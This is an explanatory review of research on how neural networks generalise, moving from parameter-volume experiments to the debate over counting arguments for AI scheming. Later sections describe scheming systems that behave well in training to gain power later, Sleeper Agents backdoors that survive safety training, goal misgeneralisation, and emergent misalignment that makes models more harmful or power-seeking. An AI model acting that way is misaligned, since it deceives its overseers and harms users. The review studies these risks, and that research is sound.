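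Peleg and Hein instead divided the output by an estimate of how steeply it can change as the input changes. This ratio measures the margin, the distance between an example and the boundary. If the output is 2 and can change by at most 4 per unit of distance, the boundary is at least half a unit away. They estimated the steepness from the training and test images alone, so their figure is not a guaranteed minimum distance.

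Among guess-and-check networks with the same normalised loss, wider networks were more accurate under Chiang and colleagues' normalisation but less accurate under Peleg and Hein's. Peleg and Hein therefore based their main findings on average test accuracy, which requires no normalisation.

By that measure, increasing width improved SGD but made little difference to guess and check. The probability that a random network fitted the training data also stayed constant as width increased. Increasing depth made guess and check worse and made SGD worse or no better. Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture. Their training sets had at most 32 images, so they don't claim that depth is always harmful.

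SGD also failed to find weights that generalise well when the narrowest LeNet had few training images. Such weights exist, because the same network fitted all its training images and generalised well when trained on 400.

### Measuring volume with a random walk

Guess and check doesn't scale to much larger training sets. With ten classes and 600 training images, a uniformly chosen function would fit with probability 10^(−600). Physicists face a similar problem when counting the arrangements of a material at an energy that random sampling almost never produces. The Wang–Landau algorithm, published in 2001, solves it with a random walk that visits rare and common energies equally often.

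Pakman and colleagues applied it to networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. They wanted to know g(A, Q), the number of weight settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. The procedure is as follows:

1. Start with a random setting, the estimate g = 1 for every pair of accuracies, and a factor f of about 2.718.
2. Flip a few weights and calculate the new training and test accuracies.
3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(old pair) / g(new pair)). Otherwise, keep the old setting.
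4. Multiply the estimate for the current pair by f, and add one to its count of visits.
5. Once every pair has received at least about 80% of the average number of visits, clear the counts, replace f with its square root and repeat from step 2. Stop when f is almost exactly 1.

Each visit to a pair raises its estimate, which makes further visits less likely. The visits even out only when the estimates are proportional to the true counts. In the earlier model with 16 parameter settings, nine settings made no test errors and one made three. With correct estimates, the walk always accepts a proposed change from no errors to three, but accepts the reverse only one time in nine. This exactly offsets the larger number of settings with no errors.

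The walk may use the test labels because it is meant to measure volume, not to train a network. The finished estimates show the test accuracy at which most interpolators lie.

#### Spirals and simulated molecules

Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, used the method on 40 training points, 20 black and 20 red, which formed the two arms of a spiral. The networks had three or four hidden layers of six or eight ReLU units. At each level of training loss, Zhang averaged test accuracy over the parameter volume and compared it with the test accuracy of 100 networks trained with Adam to the same loss.

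In all eight comparisons, the trained networks did worse on the test set than typical networks with the same loss. They got 71% to 78% of test points right, compared with 83% to 87% for the typical networks. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 2,000 reduced the difference by only one to three percentage points in each case.

Zhang measured volume only among weights below a certain size. Such a limit can itself improve generalisation, so it may explain part of the difference if the trained networks had larger weights. Still, Zhang found that gradient descent did worse than a random choice among well-fitting networks, which is the opposite of what Peleg and Hein found.

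In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended this work to larger problems by borrowing a method from simulations of molecules. They treated the weights as the positions of atoms and the loss as energy. The slope of the loss then acts as a force on the weights, which makes the search more efficient than random changes. In four machine-learning tasks, typical networks with low training loss generally did better than networks trained with SGD and similar methods. In the version published in 2026, they add that the advantage was greater in narrower networks. Pakman and colleagues note that in one example it disappeared once the network was wide enough.

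### From 30 to 600 training images

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the studies disagreed because of the size of their training sets. They tested three small convolutional networks, with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, on handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. The training sets had 30, 300 or 600 images, divided equally among ten classes. The longest calculation took 645 hours.

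They compared the test accuracy at which the volume of interpolators peaks with the test accuracy of networks trained by gradient descent. The volume falls off very quickly on either side of the peak, so guess and check would almost certainly produce a network with close to the peak accuracy. The table shows the results for the smallest network. The last column, calculated from the accuracies, is the error of guess and check divided by the error of gradient descent.

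| Dataset | Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

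Random interpolators did much better than the 10% expected from guessing, even with three images per class. Gradient descent did better still in every case, but its lead in percentage points was much smaller with 600 images than with 30. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture's bias matters more as the training set grows. The peak also narrowed with more data, so interpolators differed less in test accuracy.

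But the ratio of errors is also a sensible measure, since any gap in accuracy must shrink as both methods approach 100%. On MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. The ratio also rose for the other two networks, but on Fashion-MNIST it fell for all three. So the evidence that random sampling catches up is much stronger for Fashion-MNIST than for MNIST.

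The table's gradient descent figures come from training on all the images at once. With small batches, as in SGD, the smallest network reached only 81.7% on 600 MNIST images, which reduces the gap to 6.7 points. Random sampling seems closer to SGD here partly because the trained networks did worse.

#### Does data size explain the disagreement?

Data size can explain why Peleg and Hein found such a large advantage for SGD with at most 32 images. It explains the opposite findings less well. In Zhang's experiments, typical networks beat trained ones with only 40 training points. Pakman and colleagues count Yang and colleagues' experiments among those with large training sets, but in the binary networks gradient descent was still ahead with 600 images. The gap would have to keep shrinking and then reverse to match Yang and colleagues' results.

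The studies also differ in which networks they count. Peleg and Hein counted all networks that classified the training set correctly, as did Pakman and colleagues, while Zhang and Yang and colleagues compared networks with the same low training loss. If the weights are limited in size, a network can achieve a very low loss only by classifying the training examples confidently. This excludes networks that barely fit, and those networks may account for much of the poor generalisation. This can't be the whole explanation, because Peleg and Hein found that networks trained with SGD for only one epoch were still more accurate than guess-and-check networks with the same normalised loss.

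The effects of width and depth are no more consistent. The table shows how the accuracy of typical interpolators changed in each study.

| Source | Wider networks | Deeper networks |
|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein | little change | worse |
| Zhang | worse | better |
| Pakman and colleagues | better in five of six cases | mixed |

Alexander and colleagues proved that, for products of matrices, random interpolators generalise worse with more width and better with more depth. Zhang's spiral experiments agree with these theorems, but the image experiments don't. Pakman and colleagues suspect that the particular networks and datasets explain the disagreement.

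Binary weights leave several of these questions open. A weight of +1 or −1 can't grow or shrink, so nobody can use these networks to repeat the experiment in which a different scale of starting weights raised SGD from 83.6% to 96.3%. Gradient descent also can't change such weights in small steps, so Pakman and colleagues trained their networks with BinaryConnect, which stores a real number for each weight and uses only its sign in the network's calculations. The trained and random networks therefore had the same possible weights, but the optimiser differed from the one engineers normally use. The researchers say they wanted to isolate an effect that is otherwise hard to observe, and they leave continuous weights to future work.

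### Rare clusters of good solutions

In the ±1 perceptron, an optimiser can systematically find solutions that a random draw would almost never produce. *Entropic Gradient Descent Algorithms and Wide Flat Minima* (Pittorino, Lucibello and colleagues, 2021) reviews work on such simple networks by Baldassi and others since 2015. Even when the training labels are random, fairly simple algorithms can reach regions where solutions lie close together, although exponentially more solutions lie elsewhere.

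To see how both can be true, suppose that a perceptron with 1,000 weights has 2^500 solutions scattered far apart and another 2^300 packed closely together. A solution picked uniformly at random comes from the cluster with probability 2^(−200), or about 6 × 10^(−61). But an algorithm that changes a few weights at a time doesn't pick uniformly, and it is unlikely to find an isolated solution because none of the neighbouring settings fits the data. It can reach a dense cluster by many routes.

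Researchers measure this density with local entropy. For weights w and a distance d, Pittorino and colleagues define it as

(1/N) log(share of settings within distance d of w whose training error is no higher than that of w)

where N is the number of weights. The highest possible value is zero, which means that every setting within that distance fits the data at least as well. For an isolated solution, the value falls quickly as d increases.

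Local entropy measures how densely solutions are packed near a given parameter setting, while a function's total parameter volume includes every setting that produces it. A function can have a large total volume scattered across many isolated settings, or a smaller volume concentrated in one dense region. Results on the ±1 perceptron suggest that learning algorithms are influenced by this local density, which need not match the total volume.

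This may help explain why gradient descent beat random sampling in Pakman and colleagues' binary networks. They describe the regions it reached with small training sets as atypical. In simple networks where researchers can calculate both local entropy and test error, high local entropy goes with low test error. Pittorino and colleagues also report that cross-entropy loss and ReLU units, both standard in modern networks, tend to favour regions of high local entropy.

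Some optimisers are designed to find dense regions. *Entropy-SGD* (Chaudhari, Choromanska and colleagues, 2016) puts one training loop inside another. The inner loop takes small noisy steps around the current weights, and the outer loop then moves the weights towards the average of the points visited. This changes little in a narrow valley with steep sides, but near a wide valley it pulls the weights inwards. Replicated SGD trains several copies of a network at once and regularly pulls them towards their average, which works only if the points between them also fit the data. Both methods reduced test error without additional computation when Pittorino and colleagues tested them on standard image classifiers.

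Distance is a questionable measure for ordinary ReLU networks, because rescaling the weights on either side of a unit can change the width of the surrounding valley in the loss without changing the function. Pittorino and colleagues point out that binary weights avoid most of this ambiguity.

### The volume around one trained network

The Wang–Landau method has to visit the whole relevant range of accuracies, which limits it to small networks. Estimating the volume of the region around an already trained network takes less computation. Pakman and colleagues cite Scherlis and Belrose's *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) as an example of this approach. They point out that Scherlis and Belrose define the volume hypothesis in terms of regions with low training error, whereas Pakman and colleagues define it in terms of test error among networks that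 already fit the training data.

An estimate of the volume around one trained network leaves out the other regions of parameter space that express the same function. Reordering the units of a single 40-unit hidden layer already gives about 8 × 10^47 such regions. This factor cancels when comparing two functions only if both have the same number of equivalent regions. Finding how much of the remaining volume belongs to networks that generalise badly would also require knowing how many other regions fit the training data and how large they are.

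### Delayed generalisation as slow relaxation

If typical low-loss networks generalise better than trained ones, training may have stopped too early. Researchers have explored this idea through grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to do well on test data only much later. Grokking often appears in modular arithmetic tasks, such as predicting the remainder when the sum of two numbers is divided by 67.

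*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025) compares grokking to the behaviour of glass. A liquid that cools slowly can settle into an ordered crystal, but rapid cooling traps its molecules in a disordered arrangement that changes very slowly. On this account, gradient descent lowers the training loss so fast that the weights get stuck in a region that fits the data but doesn't generalise. The network generalises later, as its weights drift towards the larger volume of parameter space where networks generalise.

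The account predicts that an optimiser guided by volume should avoid the delay. WanD is such an optimiser, based on the molecular version of the Wang–Landau method. It eliminated grokking and found solutions that generalised despite having large weights, so small weights are not necessary for generalisation on such tasks. But WanD is a toy optimiser, and its success doesn't establish that ordinary training eventually generalises for the reason the glass analogy suggests.

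A trained network may differ from a typical one even after grokking. In *The Grokked Illusion*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026) compared two small transformers that added numbers modulo 67. They trained one for 120 epochs with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights at each step. They sampled the other from the region of largest volume at its level of training loss, using a simulation that ran for 120 million epochs. Both networks had the same overall weight size, had learned from about half of the 4,489 possible pairs, and got every test pair right.

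The researchers then trained both networks further on the original examples mixed with 500 new ones, until each had memorised almost all of them. The table shows how many of the original test pairs each network still got right.

| New examples | Trained with AdamW | Sampled by volume |
|---|---|---|
| Random | about 75% | about 95% |
| x² + y, modulo 37 | about 84% | above 98% |
| x + y, modulo 37 | about 97% | about 100% |

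Before the new examples, the two networks gave the same answers on all the training and test pairs, so they expressed the same function on those inputs. They differed only in which of that function's many parameter settings each method chose. An optimiser could therefore find functions in proportion to their parameter volume and still choose unusual settings within each function. That choice would affect later training but not test error.

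Several of the sampled network's weight matrices changed much more during the extra training than the other network's did, yet the sampled network forgot less. Zhang, Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that it started in a larger region of good solutions. They also found that its attention layers used many more independent directions. One weight matrix used about 97, compared with two in the other network. They repeated the extra training ten times for each kind of new example, but always from the same two networks, so the size of the difference could change with another pair.

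## What counting arguments show about trained models

A counting argument infers that an outcome is likely because most of the possibilities lead to it. Applied to overfitting, it goes like this:

1. Most functions that fit the training data generalise badly.
2. Training picks a function that fits the training data.
3. Therefore, training probably picks a function that generalises badly.

The binomial count and the random-label experiment established that both premises are true of large image classifiers. But the conclusion is false, so the inference is invalid.

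Most functions that fit the training data have high test error. It follows that a trained model will probably have high test error only if training is about equally likely to pick each of those functions. Similarly, most lottery tickets lose, so yours will probably lose if every ticket has the same chance. If the draw were rigged so that yours won nine times out of ten, the number of losing tickets would hardly matter.

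Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, show how wrong it can be to assume that training picks uniformly at random from the functions that fit the data. In their example, a network learns to add two numbers of up to four digits, which gives 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. After training on 992 problems, about 10^430,096,561 functions still fit the data. Belrose and Pope report that the share of these with more than 50% test accuracy was too small for their software to compute. The formula for functions with several possible labels puts it at about one in 10^185,000,000. A function picked uniformly at random from those that fit would get about one unseen sum in 20,000 right, yet real networks generalise on this task.

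Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can express functions that fit the training data but generalise badly. Goldstein's team rewarded a two-class network for wrong answers on a separate set of examples. The network still fitted the training data almost perfectly, but its test accuracy was below 53%, compared with 98.5% for ordinary training. The bad solutions were often close to the good one in parameter space, but ordinary training did not reach them.

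### The principle of indifference

People often defend the missing premise with the principle of indifference, under which we give every possibility the same probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. This works for dice, but Belrose and Pope point out that manufacturers design dice to land on each side equally often. Without such knowledge, the probabilities depend on how we divide up the possibilities.

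*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem. Draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

- If we choose the two endpoints at random, the probability is 1/3. With one endpoint at a corner of the triangle, the other must land on the third of the circle between the other two corners.
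- If we choose a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle, the probability is 1/2, because the point must lie in the inner half of the radius.
- If we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, the probability is 1/4. The midpoint must lie in a smaller circle with half the radius and so a quarter of the area.

All three methods treat something as uniformly distributed, and the question doesn't specify which method to use.

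The same thing happens in the eight-input problem when a model has 16 parameter settings and all of them fit the training data.

| Treated as equally likely | Probability of no test errors | Average test error |
|---|---|---|
| The eight consistent functions | 12.5% | 50% |
| The four possible numbers of errors, from 0 to 3 | 25% | 50% |
| The 16 parameter settings | 56% | 25% |

If we know that the learner draws parameter settings at random, the last row is correct, and we no longer need the principle of indifference.

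### The parallel argument about scheming

Belrose and Pope were mainly interested in a different counting argument, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes in his report *Scheming AIs*. An AI system schemes if it behaves well in training only because this serves some other goal, such as gaining power later. On this argument, a system that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward in training, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well for now would serve nearly all of them. There are therefore "more" schemers than non-schemers that earn high reward, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

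Belrose and Pope reply that the counting argument for scheming has the same form as the overfitting argument. In that argument, there are "more" networks that overfit than networks that generalise, because networks that generalise must give specific answers on new inputs, while networks that overfit can give any answer. Since this reasoning leads to the false conclusion that trained networks should overfit, they reject its form. They put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

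Belrose and Pope also consider rescuing the argument by applying indifference only to the things that explain everything else, as the philosopher Michael Huemer suggests. If an AI system had a separate slot for its goal, and the goal explained its behaviour, we could treat all goals as equally likely without treating all behaviours that way. The comparison with overfitting would then fail. Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces such a slot, because a system that can pursue any goal has to store a lot of information that is useless for its current one. They see a goal as only a convenient summary of how a system behaves.

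In a comment on the essay, Matthew Barnett agreed that the counting argument is weak but saw little need for this last step. He expects people to build AI systems that pursue goals in the ordinary sense, whatever a goal turns out to be.

### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that the overfitting argument fails because it counts functions when it should count algorithms or parameter settings. In his example, the training data are points on a straight line. Counting functions gives only one way to learn the line, but many ways to memorise the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere. Hubinger argues that there are also many ways to learn the line, because many programs compute it, and one can make more by adding comments or other code that never affects the output.

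Another commenter put numbers on this idea. Suppose a network is like a program that fills one megabyte, or 8 million bits.

| | Lookup table of the training data | Algorithm for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Space required | 4,000,000 bits | 8,000 bits |
| Space left over | 4,000,000 bits | 7,992,000 bits |
| Number of such programs | about 2^4,000,000 | about 2^7,992,000 |

The programs that contain the algorithm all express the same function, while the lookup tables can express a vast number of functions. Counting functions therefore favours the tables, but counting programs favours the algorithm by a factor of 2^3,992,000. Unused parameters gave small teacher networks the same advantage in the proofs of Buzaglo and colleagues. The algorithm's advantage grows with the training set because, as *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) argues, even the most efficiently encoded table gets longer with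 every entry.

A third kind of program uses a detector to recognise training inputs, runs the algorithm on those, and does something else on all other inputs. If the detector takes d bits, such programs are 2^d times rarer than programs that contain only the algorithm. When new inputs come from the same source as the training data, the detector has to recognise the training inputs individually, so d is large. But when a simple feature such as the date separates the two, d might be only 20. Programs with that detector would be about a million times rarer, but there could be many different detectors. The commenter concluded that there is no strong counting argument against programs that output nonsense on new inputs if a simple feature separates those inputs from the training data.

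Belrose doubted that counting programs helps the case for scheming. She argued that training adjusts the parameters of a fixed-size network and doesn't search through programs of different lengths. Hubinger answered that he used programs only as a convenient illustration. He would be happy to count parameter settings instead, but he thought researchers didn't understand them well enough to do so effectively. Belrose replied that "more parameter settings produce schemers" is then an empirical claim that could easily be false.

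Hubinger seems right that the overfitting example doesn't refute every counting argument. Randomly drawn networks that fit the training data do much better than chance on new images, so a count weighted by parameter volume gives the right answer about overfitting. Belrose also seems right that nobody has done such a count for scheming.

General principles can't establish whether parameter volume favours honest or scheming systems, because unused parameters don't always favour simple functions. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* describes a learner that fits polynomials and has more unused parameters when the polynomial is complicated. If parameter volume determined what this learner chose, it would prefer complicated polynomials. Which functions have more volume depends on the parameter-function map, and no one has worked out that map for honest and scheming systems.

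Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, thinks unused space favours scheming. He argues that "the goal is helpfulness" takes longer to specify than "the goal is" followed by whatever happens to be in memory. Any goal in memory is compatible with good performance if the system is capable enough to realise that behaving well in training serves that goal. Byrnes concedes that this assumes a system that can already plan and deceive, and that deception takes more computation than honesty. He would agree that counting provides negligible evidence if such scheming were unlikely for other reasons. His argument also requires a network's goal to be something like an entry in memory, which Belrose and Pope deny.

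### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith points out that two other arguments in his report depend on the path that training takes, which a count does not include. In the first, a model acquires a long-term goal that happens to correlate with good performance. Once it understands that it is in training, it behaves well to protect that goal. In the second, training has already given a model an imperfect goal, and the smallest change that achieves maximum reward turns the model into a schemer instead of correcting the goal. Carlsmith grants that the variety of possible goals plays some part in both arguments, but he considers them distinct from the counting argument.

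Carlsmith also defends a weaker, "hazy" version of the counting argument. Many goals could lead to scheming, and we don't know which goals SGD favours, so we should take scheming seriously. Belrose and Pope object that the same reasoning would have told us to take overfitting seriously. Carlsmith accepts this and thinks that taking overfitting seriously would have been reasonable before anyone had seen the evidence.

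He compares SGD to a man named Bob, who ate out in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican and one Indian. If we know nothing else about Bob, a Chinese restaurant is a good guess. Suppose we then learn that last week he went golfing, although the city has 1,000 cinemas and only 100 golf courses. Counting venues would have led us to guess wrongly about Bob's leisure, but this tells us little about his taste in food. Similarly, the fact that SGD avoids overfitting is evidence against scheming only if SGD favours some property that good generalisers share with honest systems and that schemers lack. Simplicity is an obvious candidate, but schemers might have simpler goals than honest systems.

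Belrose and Pope give two reasons why training might not produce schemers. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. Scheming also seems to need chains of if-then reasoning, which are hard to carry out in networks that behave like collections of shallow ones. The second reason is weaker for models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Carlsmith finds evidence about which models SGD actually tends to produce much more interesting than the philosophy of indifference, and thinks it could quickly outweigh any counting argument.

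Hubinger cited his team's *Sleeper Agents* experiments as evidence of this kind. The researchers trained models to misbehave when a certain trigger appeared, then gave them safety training. The behaviour persisted in large models but not in small ones. A critic replied that the persistence of a behaviour researchers have trained in is little evidence of whether training would produce it unprompted. This criticism seems fair, since the experiments tested whether training removes scheming, not how often it creates it.

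Another commenter objected that networks avoid overfitting only because engineers spent years finding techniques to prevent it, and that nobody has yet done the same for scheming. The random-label experiment counts against the first claim, because the small Inception network generalised well with those techniques switched off. However, the network's architecture was itself the product of years of work.

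The estimate of 0.1% doesn't follow from the failure of the counting argument. Barnett called the estimate too confident. He finds it more plausible that scheming would arise because training itself rewards systems that deceive. Belrose answered that she saw no need to address this possibility without a concrete account of how it would happen.

### Functions that agree on all the training data

The evidence against the overfitting argument comes from measured error on test inputs that resemble the training inputs. Scheming is about situations that don't occur in training. A schemer that behaves well throughout training gives the same outputs there as an honest system.

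The eight-input problem has a harmless version of this difficulty. "An odd number of 1s" and "exactly one 1" disagree only on the input 111. Suppose 111 never occurs in the training data or in a test set from the same source. Both functions then have zero error on every input that occurs, so a perfect test score can't show which one a network has learned. The data also never change the prior odds between them. If the three-unit network's prior makes "exactly one 1" 13 times as probable as the odd rule, it remains 13 times as probable after a million examples that don't include 111.

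The same problem arises with goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a lemma about environments in which two goals lead to the same behaviour. An agent trained in such an environment may keep its abilities elsewhere but pursue the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralisation. The lemma shows that this can happen, but not how likely it is.

The standard example, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same place during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the usual place.

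A reviewer of Belrose and Pope's essay notes that randomising the coin's position in about 2% of training episodes stopped the agent from going to the coin's usual place instead of seeking the coin. If "go to the usual place" fails in all of those episodes, its chance of fitting 500 training episodes is 0.98^500, or about 0.00004. This explains why the agent stopped following that rule, but not why it learned to seek the coin, since countless stranger rules also fit the same episodes. The reviewer argues that the agent didn't learn those rules because they are more complicated.

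A preference for simplicity won't always help in this way. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that human values may involve many special rules, edge cases and subtle distinctions, so training could favour a simpler and more dangerous alternative. This could happen even if only the intended behaviour fits the data perfectly, because training may end with a slightly worse fit. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also treats inductive biases as deciding which goals carry over to new situations. It rates a path to deceptive alignment, a close relative of scheming, as anywhere from "very unlikely" to "plausible", depending on those biases and on how people use the system.

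A commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* argued that although we may not know the right way to distribute probability over goals, almost every way of doing so gives friendly goals a tiny share. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments and responded with an analogy. The author supposed that hardly any of the possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution often produces clever animals with legs. The author still allows that counts provide some evidence, but less the further they are from the way developers train AI systems.

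### How models behave outside their training data

Recent experiments suggest that trained networks don't behave like random picks from the functions that fit their training data, even in situations unlike that data. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers placed trained agents in new environments with two objects and recorded which one they went for. A model with a few parameters, from the psychology of learning by association, fitted these preferences well.

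For language models, much of the evidence concerns emergent misalignment. When researchers fine-tune a model (train it further) on a narrow task such as writing insecure code, it starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The new examples don't seem to require this, since a model that wrote insecure code but otherwise behaved as before would also fit them. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for such alternatives by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong cases of a model that fitted the examples at least as well and behaved better on other questions. They could also use a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards, which suggests that its earlier training had already shaped the outcome.

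*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that the effect weakens for prompts that the original model represents very differently from the fine-tuning data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found it sensitive to seemingly minor features of the data. Differences in response length largely explained why a few well-behaved examples appeared to undo the misalignment almost at once. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) still describes the reason for such broad generalisation as an open question.

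Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) ran the most systematic test in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They tried to strengthen each of 24 traits in three language models, for example by fine-tuning on 50 demonstrations, and measured how the other traits changed. The table shows how well various methods predicted these side effects of fine-tuning. A correlation of 1 would mean a method ranked the side effects perfectly.

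| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the side effects |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on other models | 0.71 |
| Telling the model in its instructions to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Training the trait by reinforcement learning instead | 0.42 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | up to 0.35 |
| Correlations between traits in humans | 0.32 |

If training had picked a function at random from those that fit the 50 demonstrations, one model's behaviour would not have predicted another's. The correlation of 0.71 suggests a strong shared bias, though two of the three models were versions of the same one, so some agreement was to be expected. The lower correlation for reinforcement learning suggests that the bias depends on the training method as well as the model.

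Belrose and Pope wrote that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that generalise the way humans want. Hunter and colleagues measured the side effects of fine-tuning, which were often unwanted. Fine-tuning for cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests, by 0.84 standard deviations on average, and training a model to claim that it is sentient often made it more power-seeking.
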